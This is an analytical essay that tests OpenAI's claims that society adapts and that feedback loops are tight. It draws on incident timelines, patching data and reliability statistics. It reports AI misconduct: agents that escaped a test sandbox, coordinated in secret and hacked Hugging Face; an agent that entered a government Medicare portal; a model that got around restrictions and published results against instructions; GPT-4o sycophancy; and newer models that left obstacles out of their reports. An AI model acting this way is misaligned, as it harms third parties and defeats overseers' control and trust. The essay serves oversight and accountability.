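*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may well be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because we'd expect a slow start under either view.

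The two camps also disagree about dates. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. When its team pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, the two declined, saying such forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview. They say their thesis is "almost tautological" in many readers' minds, and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. This is consistent with their prediction of slow effects rather than slow technical progress, but it makes their view a poor substitute for a dated claim about adaptation. They are planning an early-warning system for when AI agents become capable enough to have transformative effects in various fields, and they accept that reaching those thresholds would strain their thesis much more.

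### Adoption, jobs and rules

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). This covers only the first step in how firms adjust, because a shop that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department. In Bernardi's terms, the survey mostly measures diffusion, and it can't show whether anyone is safer.

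For workers, the best-known evidence comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Their original 2025 study used payroll records to compare young workers in occupations with different exposure to AI. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The comparison isn't an experiment, so other changes in hiring could account for part of the gap. It also doesn't show whether these young people adapted by moving into other good jobs or couldn't find work, so it leaves open how well the labour market adjusted.

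The European Union provides the clearest evidence on rules. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. These were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In July 2026 a new law moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because the original law set dates, we can measure the delay, which is sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second.

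The delay doesn't show that the EU made a mistake. Lawmakers who postpone rules that companies can't yet follow may be learning, and a defender of OpenAI could reasonably call that adaptation. But that defender must then count it as a failure if the new dates slip too. We also can't tell from the dates whether the duties will reduce harm once they apply. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay on an OpenAI blog, Ball (2026) makes the related point that people can lose their power to act even if they are politically free on paper.

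### How quickly organizations fix known flaws

Software patching is a defence against a named harm, and the data on it is unusually good. When attackers exploit a flaw in a program, the US cybersecurity agency CISA can add the flaw to a public catalogue. Organizations that use the program then have to install the maker's repair, or patch.

Verizon, the telecoms company, studied how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with the flaws in this catalogue. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organization had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11.

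The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records and published its own analysis, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which counts instances of each flaw. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The total also grew, from about 296 million to 527 million, so organizations closed far more instances by day 28 (roughly 343 million, up from 216 million) even though they closed a smaller share. Qualys sells tools for this work, and Abbasi concludes that organizations need to automate it, but the figures are useful even to someone who doesn't accept his conclusion.

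Attackers have become faster. The mean time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google's security firm Mandiant estimates that it fell to −7 days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). A negative number means that, on average, attackers begin before a patch is available.

The figures of −7 and 43 days measure time differently and cover different sets of flaws, so the gap between them doesn't mean that defenders are 50 days behind. A few extreme cases can also shift a mean substantially. In a related measure, Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA at 5 days in 2025, but the mean at 28.5.

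None of this shows that AI caused the decline. Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 the direct result of AI, and Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predate the latest frontier models. The figures do suggest that defenders had little spare capacity before those models arrived. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes, including one run by the software project cURL, that closed because they couldn't handle the backlog.

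### OpenAI's own doubts about the pace

OpenAI has acknowledged several times that society might not keep up. In 2023 it wrote that slowing down at critical moments might be important to give society enough time to adapt, even if solving the technical problem of aligning AI didn't require it. In November 2025 it distinguished "normal technology", which society can handle with conventional policy, from superintelligence arriving at unprecedented speed, against which typical regulation might not do much. OpenAI placed the AI of that time roughly in the first group and recommended minimal additional regulation for most uses of it, but gave no test for when AI would move into the second.

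In April 2026 Altman expected periods when AI developers and governments would have to solve serious societal problems "before proceeding further". Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went furthest in June, when they called for an international organization that could, among other things, slow frontier development "when needed, so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September Pachocki was saying he hoped the industry would slow down.

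The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* found the June call somewhat awkward beside the goals in the same post, which included building an automated AI researcher and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. A defender can answer that OpenAI can consistently want both a powerful technology and a brake on it, and that it had raised the possibility of slowing down from the start. I think that answers a charge of hypocrisy, but it leaves the adaptation claim vague.

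Releasing AI in steps was supposed to give society time to adapt. OpenAI now accepts that the steps might come too quickly and that someone may have to slow them "when needed". As with the exit clause of 2023, it gives no measure for deciding when that is. The proposed organization would also have to be created first.

### A claim about one harm

OpenAI could make the claim testable by narrowing it to a prediction that a specific defence against a specific harm will reach a stated level of coverage before the company releases a model at the next capability level. It would have to publish the harm, the defence and the level of coverage beforehand.

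For patching, the harm could be break-ins through flaws in CISA's catalogue. The indicator could be the share of instances of those flaws that organizations close within 28 days of listing, and the deadline could be OpenAI's first release at the next cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. The threshold could be that the share is no lower than a year earlier, which is about the least that "keep pace" could mean. On Abbasi's figures, the share fell from 73% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. OpenAI made no such claim, but if it had made one about a release at the end of 2025, the claim would have failed.

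The indicator must be chosen in advance. Otherwise, people can reach whichever verdict they like by choosing among figures that may all be correct. A defender could point out that organizations closed more instances than ever, or switch to detection and cite Kutscher, who reports that organizations were the first to notice an intrusion in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43%. A critic could reply that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14.

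Patching also can't stop attackers from exploiting a flaw before a patch exists. A claim about such flaws would need a different indicator, such as how quickly organizations detect and isolate an intruder.

Proponents can also use the claim to make predictions. Altman expects AI models to help secure software, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that defenders could use the most advanced systems before attackers have anything comparable. If this is working, the share of catalogued flaws that organizations fully fix should recover. Verizon's 2026 study covers the year to October 2025, so its next one should cover the year to October 2026. A proponent could predict now that the share will rise from 26% to at least its earlier level of 38% in that next study. If it stays below 38%, the claim will have failed for this harm and period, however many patches organizations installed.

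OpenAI could object that such a condition lets the slowest organizations block its releases, and that withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it to fix flaws. These are good reasons not to ban a release automatically whenever a target is missed. OpenAI could instead give the model to defenders first, or release it anyway and state publicly that the defence isn't ready. It would then have to argue that the remaining harm is worth accepting, as Altman did in October 2026.

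## How tight the feedback loops are

The feedback loop that OpenAI calls "tight" has six stages. A failure occurs, someone detects it, someone traces its cause, and the company corrects it, verifies that the correction works, and discloses the failure to the people affected and to others who could learn from it. The order can vary, because a company can sometimes undo a change before it knows what was wrong, and it can disclose a failure at any point after detecting it.

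A company can be quick at one stage and slow at another. It might notice a fault on the first day but take two months to work out that it matters.

### Latency and growth

Loop latency is the time from when a failure first occurs to a verified correction. It has to be measured from occurrence rather than discovery, because otherwise a company that rarely looked for failures could still report short latencies.

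Whether a given latency is short depends on how fast AI is changing. If some quantity doubles every D days, then over a latency of L days it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

One candidate for the quantity is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall between these two figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, or about 122 days.

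The formula also works in the other direction. If G is the most growth anyone is willing to accept before a lesson takes effect, the longest acceptable latency is

L = D × log₂ G

For 10% growth, that is 27 days when the horizon doubles every 196 days and 17 days when it doubles every 122. A company that always took 25 days to fix its faults would have met this standard on the older trend but would miss it now.

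The time horizon measures task length, which is only loosely related to danger. The formula also assumes development continues while the company works on the fix, so it overstates the growth if the company pauses training, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. For some failures, the number of users matters more than capability.

### A quick repair of a fault that users had rewarded

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

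According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman announced on April 29, about five days after the rollout began, that free users had the old version again and paying users would have it later that day.

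Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The tests it did have looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' impression and launched the model.

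Users' approval had also helped make the model sycophantic. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably pushed the model toward agreeing, and it weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then relied on users' approval again when it decided to launch. The feedback was already fast and plentiful, but because it rewarded sycophancy, more or faster feedback would probably have made the model worse.

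OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. The software developer Simon Willison had called its first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second to "a good outage postmortem" (Willison, 2025). The episode supports the doctrine's defenders, because a fault that the tests had missed showed up in use, and within about a week OpenAI had reversed it, explained it and promised new tests. But the rollback only restored an older model. Later updates would show whether OpenAI had learned to train on user feedback without producing the same fault.

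### Distress among ChatGPT's users

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It was researching emotional reliance, but the work wasn't yet part of its release process.

Two days later, on May 4, 2025, *Rolling Stone* described people whose partners and relatives had developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. On the day they sued, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

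On October 27, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These figures count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been just as unwell without it, and some may have found it helpful. OpenAI had to fix ChatGPT's bad answers to people in that state. On difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, but it set the standard and ran the test itself. Because it chose hard conversations,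 the 9% failure rate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

Families and journalists publicly raised the alarm months before OpenAI published any rates. The delay is partly understandable because these conversations are rare and hard to classify. But the harm from such a delay grows with the number of people using the product, so a moderately slow loop can do substantial harm even if the model hardly improves. OpenAI would also have to repeat the count with the same method to show whether the problem is shrinking.

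### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The earliest related activity came two months earlier, on May 8, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving each other messages, and by May 26 some had reached the internet without permission. A team inside OpenAI saw both that month. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

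On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, which also wiped the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again and had regained internet access, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but says Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. The company connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

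OpenAI therefore had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in, but it was slow to understand what it had detected. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a damaged service with some security holes. They fixed these but didn't change the agents' behaviour, and the failure came back within days.

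Training had also been reinforcing some of this behaviour. During one run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch, and some received rewards for results they got that way. As with the thumbs-up button, an automatic feedback loop was strengthening a fault before the people in charge recognized it.

Hugging Face worked much faster, using AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. Filters meant to prevent attacks can therefore slow the feedback loop by delaying victims' investigations.

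OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, five weeks after admitting its involvement. In the meantime, people outside the company asked for more details, including Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted them "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face*). Other companies did learn from the early disclosure. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar behaviour, and both it and Meta reported that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI also went back through its own records and found another break-in.

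### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a government minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The delays are unusually well documented because the government later released the emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence in Australian time:

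- June 19: the agent gets into the portal.
- August 12: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally.
- September 10: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, uses for tip-offs from the public.
- September 11: staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- September 15: the agency confirms that the portal has a flaw.

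OpenAI took 83 days to tell the government, or 84 counting from June 18, the US date when the agent got in, to September 10 in Australia. If the time horizon of leading models doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 60% in 84 days (2^(84/122) ≈ 1.6). With METR's faster doubling time of 89 days, it would have nearly doubled.

For up to 54 of those days OpenAI didn't know about the break-in, and for at least 29 it knew but hadn't told the Australians. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, but OpenAI could have ended the second at any time by sending an email. The government's systems also missed the intrusion completely, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and his office didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email.

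OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing on October 6. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. It would now notify affected parties immediately. It also monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper internet use. Kwon said this had already let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

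Going from 83 days to two would be a huge improvement. But it's one case, and to compare the figures we'd need to know whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery.

The table applies the growth formula to all four cases, using a doubling time of 122 days throughout.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Rollout begins, April 24, 2025 | Rollback finishes, April 29 | 5 | 1.03 times |
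| Distress among users | *Rolling Stone* article, May 4, 2025 | OpenAI publishes rates and test results, October 27 | 176 | 2.7 times |
| Hugging Face | First related activity, May 8, 2026 | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents, July 20 | 73 | 1.5 times |
| Medicare portal | Agent gets in, June 19, 2026 | OpenAI emails the agency, September 10 | 83 | 1.6 times |

The last three rows understate how long the feedback loops took. Bad answers to people in distress began before the magazine wrote about them, and in the other two cases the measured time ends before anyone had verified a correction.

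### A failure that "reinforced" the doctrine

On July 20, 2026, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published its post on long-horizon models, which can work on a problem alone for hours or days. A limited group inside the company had been using one. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI's tests hadn't caught this behavior.

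OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the whole series of steps, since a series can be unacceptable even when each step looks fine. Then it restored limited access.

In one of the failures, OpenAI had told the model to share some results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model also posted them to a public project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the project cite it. The results were a harmless improvement in how to train a small language model, but OpenAI couldn't have taken them back if they had been dangerous.

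The post concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". A result can raise our confidence in a claim only if some other result would have lowered it, and it is unclear what result would have done so here. If the tests had caught everything, OpenAI could have taken that as evidence of careful iteration, and if outsiders had found the faults first, it could have called the episode a lesson.

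OpenAI didn't say what that other result would have been, but several would have been reasonable:

- Someone outside the company discovers the failures first.
- The model does serious, irreversible damage before OpenAI pauses it.
- The same kind of failure returns after the repairs.
- Longer testing in a sealed environment would have exposed the same faults at little extra cost.

OpenAI has a decent answer to the first three. While only a limited group had access, it found the faults that its original tests had missed, and it reports no serious harm. It also tested the repairs by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. After several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the new safeguards.

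The replay was a useful but limited check. The model doesn't always misbehave the same way twice, so a replay without misbehavior might be luck. OpenAI also graded the severity of the misses itself. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have tried to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran.

The fourth result is harder to rule out, and it matters most for choosing between policies. The limited trial shows that watching a model at work catches things that a fixed set of tests misses. But a company that never released anything could have run the same trial, so it doesn't show that releasing models to the public is safer than holding them back. Whether internal use counts as deployment is a separate question.

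The day after the post, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI (2026) says it had deliberately switched off the safeguards described in the post during the hacking test because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Some evidence suggests the safeguards would have helped. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later ran an automatic review system on some of the agents' work from the attack, and the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions.

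So OpenAI had repaired the fault in one place and left a similar one exposed in another. The long-horizon loop closed in July only if a correction counts as verified once it works in the setting where the failure first appeared. It was still open if the company also had to check the other places where the same failure could happen, and that stricter standard makes more sense for a safety strategy that depends on carrying lessons from one system to the next.

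### Reporting deadlines

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure of incidents. Two American states and the European Union already set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | First report due | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
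| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary, published in 2025 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to someone's health | When the company becomes aware that its model was involved |

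All of these deadlines are shorter than the 29 or more days OpenAI waited after recording the Medicare incident. But SB 53 mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't have applied to a break-in that exposed health statistics and file names. The EU code would have applied only if the breach counted as serious.

The reporting deadlines also run from when the developer learns of the incident, so none of these rules would have shortened the 54 days before that. A company that searches its records less thoroughly will have fewer deadlines to meet. The rules require a report to a public authority, not to the victim. Services Australia needed to know about the hole in its portal, and it wouldn't have learned of it from a filing in Sacramento.

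OpenAI has made one commitment about an earlier stage. CyberScoop reports that staff will be alerted within 30 minutes when monitoring detects a problem, and that work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. Outsiders with access to the logs could check this. The automatic pause is probably more important than the alert, because on June 27 the alert reached staff and they let the evaluation continue. How well the pause works will depend largely on who can mark a problem as resolved.

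### A loop with a length

OpenAI could replace "tight feedback loop" with a claim about every serious failure that begins in a given year. It would have to define "serious" beforehand, for example as any unauthorized access to someone else's system or any change to a public model that the company has to reverse. The claim might read:

- The median loop latency is at most 7 days, and the 90th percentile is at most 17.
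- OpenAI's staff or monitors find at least 80% of the failures before anyone outside does.
- No more than 10% of the failures recur within six months of a verified correction.

The 17-day figure assumes that 10% growth is acceptable and that the doubling time is four months. The other numbers are illustrations, and OpenAI would have to choose and defend its own. If it missed any of them, the claim would have failed for that year.

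The median alone would hide the worst cases. Suppose a company has ten serious failures, fixes eight of them in five days each, and still hasn't fixed the other two after 100 days. The median is five days, but the 90th percentile is more than 100. Both figures have to include unfixed failures, counting the days each has been open so far, or the company could improve its results by never fixing the hard ones.

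The four cases above are known because they went badly, so nobody can calculate OpenAI's real median from them. But three of the four took far longer than 17 days. If OpenAI had fewer than 30 serious failures between April 2025 and September 2026, those three alone would have put its 90th percentile over the 17-day limit. If it had several hundred and fixed nearly all of them within days, it could have met the limit. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the full list of failures.

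The share of failures that OpenAI finds first needs similar care. The Medicare break-in would count in the company's favour because it found the intrusion and the government didn't, yet the portal's owners were unaware of it for 83 days. The share is more useful as an early warning that monitoring is becoming less effective. Business Today reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, because advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. If he is right, outsiders will start finding a larger share of the failures, even if OpenAI's staff respond to alerts as fast as they do now.

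OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025. It may well find more old failures, each with a latency of months, so its record could get worse because it searched more thoroughly. Grouping failures by the date they began would keep those old cases from counting against a later year. OpenAI would also need to publish how much of each year's activity it had searched, since a year might have no known failures only because nobody had checked.

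## What "low stakes" is measured against

A slow feedback loop is tolerable if failures do little damage while it runs. In 2023 OpenAI called the stakes "relatively low", which can mean three things:

- **Small harm:** each failure does little damage.
- **Reversible harm:** people can undo whatever damage a failure does.
- **Comparatively less harm:** a failure today does less damage than a failure of a later, stronger system could.

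A failure can meet one description of "low stakes" without meeting the others. When OpenAI's long-horizon model posted results to a public GitHub project, the harm was tiny, but OpenAI couldn't take the results back. A faulty update that locked a million people out of their bank accounts for a day would do much more harm, but nearly all of it would be reversible.

### A comparison that always comes out right

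The comparative reading fits the word "relatively" best, and it is almost impossible to refute. Let S(t) be the most harm that a system released at time t could do. If AI keeps getting more capable, and more capable systems can do more harm, then

S(t) < S(t + 1) for every t

If stakes are measured against those of later models, they are relatively low on every date, including the day before a disaster. If a model caused $10 billion of damage, a defender of the doctrine could answer that next year's model would have caused more, and would probably be right.

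Altman told Axios (2026) on September 2, 2026, that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. If Altman was right, Astra's stakes, regardless of its capabilities, were low relative to those of later models.

The comparative claim would prove false only if AI became safer. If safeguards improved faster than capabilities, later systems would be less dangerous than today's, and today's stakes would be high by comparison.

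The comparison does support part of OpenAI's argument. If developers are bound to make a certain mistake once, they should make it with a weaker system, provided that the lesson carries over to stronger ones. But a mistake made now could still do unacceptable harm, even if the same mistake would do more harm later with a stronger system.

### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, proposed a sharper standard in *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). He called a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the AI's average behavior matters, over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. The definition excludes any AI that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. Christiano wanted to isolate a research problem,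 not to describe OpenAI's products, but his definition compares the damage with the speed of correction, which "relatively" leaves out.

He also gave a formal version. An AI makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the final outcome, assuming the AI behaves well from then on. Let k be the latency, here the number of decisions before developers can retrain the AI on what it has done. The most damage it can do before correction is then about ρk. Christiano's goal is to keep the AI's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned AI, within a constant multiple of

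ρk√T

Because of the square root, an AI that makes 100 times as many decisions has a shortfall only 10 times as large, so its average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Defenders of iterative deployment hope for something close to this, with early mistakes that do some harm but matter less as corrections accumulate. Mathematicians can prove such a bound only for simple learning problems. Christiano argued less formally that something similar should hold for neural networks.

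The formula implies that fast correction can make up for bad decisions only when each one does little damage, as two invented examples show. In the first, a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, the worst possible answer does $1 of damage, and developers need five days to correct a fault. Here ρk is $5 billion, which the chatbot would reach only if every answer were as bad as possible. Correcting faults in one day would cut the figure to $1 billion. In the second, an agent could shut down a national power grid with one decision, causing $100 billion of damage. No feedback loop is fast enough to help, because the first bad decision does all the damage.

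The formula also treats ρ as fixed, but a company that releases ever stronger systems keeps raising it. Retraining helps only if developers can tell good decisions from bad ones. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward did not meet that condition in 2025, when it helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Christiano warned that even a low-stakes world isn't necessarily safe, because things could go wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Emotional reliance on chatbots might be harm of this kind, since it can build up without any single conversation doing much damage. A limit on the harm from each failure therefore has to be paired with a limit on the total harm.

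### What a clean record can show

Millions of people use OpenAI's models every day without incident, and statistics can tell us how reassuring that is. Suppose each interaction has the same probability p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n interactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

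1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is very accurate when p is small. A million interactions without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 per million. At a billion interactions a day, that rate would produce 3,000 failures a day.

For common failures, this arithmetic supports OpenAI's doctrine. A product with a billion interactions a day reaches 3 billion in three days, which is more tests than any laboratory could run and enough to lower the upper bound to one failure a day.

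Rare catastrophes take longer to rule out. Suppose people would tolerate a certain kind of catastrophe at most once every ten years. Ruling out a higher rate would take three times that long, thirty years, without one, with the same model used in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about eleven weeks later. Eleven weeks without a catastrophe would rule out only rates higher than about one every four weeks.

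Altman described the temptation in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reports that he had resolved not to give OpenAI's coding agent full access to his computer, but did so after two hours. He worried that such agents' failures are "maybe catastrophic, but the rates are so low" that people will slide into trusting them.

Monitoring can also miss failures, so a clean record doesn't prove there were none. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 30/n. OpenAI went up to 54 days without noticing that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and its records during that time would have understated its failures.

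The same bound applies to safety tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could instead attack decoy systems outside the assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if there were 100 tests, zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

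OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra built for security professionals. In a similar decoy test without explicit safety instructions, it broke into systems outside its assignment in 0.07% of cases, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. It never did so when given the instructions. Testers would need about 4,300 runs without a break-in to rule out a rate as low as 0.07%.

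### When the bound lapses

The 3/n bound describes one model in one pattern of use. Once OpenAI replaces the model, p may change, and n starts again from zero. Anyone who wants to count the old record towards the new model has to argue that the two fail in similar ways.

GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter model, Sol, were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules in early tests, and they more often left out obstacles they had met when reporting on their work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and was still investigating the omissions. A clean record for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor predictor of either fault in the newer models.

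The bound can stop holding even if the model stays the same. A million harmless conversations are weak evidence of what the model will do once it can run commands on a server. Most of those conversations also come from people who aren't trying to cause a failure, whereas an attacker keeps searching for a request that works. And if a thousand copies of a model share messages, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack, their results can't be counted as a thousand independent trials.

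OpenAI accepted a version of this point in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It called past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but said new deployments may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

### What OpenAI's own ratings imply

The framework's risk levels can be used to date the low-stakes period. The framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level when it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind.

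In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon. Three months later, OpenAI rated a model High for the first time.

| Date | Rating | Model | Ability that defines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent | Helps someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat |
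| February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex | Removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| November 2026 | High, self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer |

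OpenAI gave the first two ratings as precautions, without having established that the models had these capabilities. It gave the Critical rating after direct evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. However, Infobae reports that no model, including GPT-6.2 Astra, solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in an outside evaluation.

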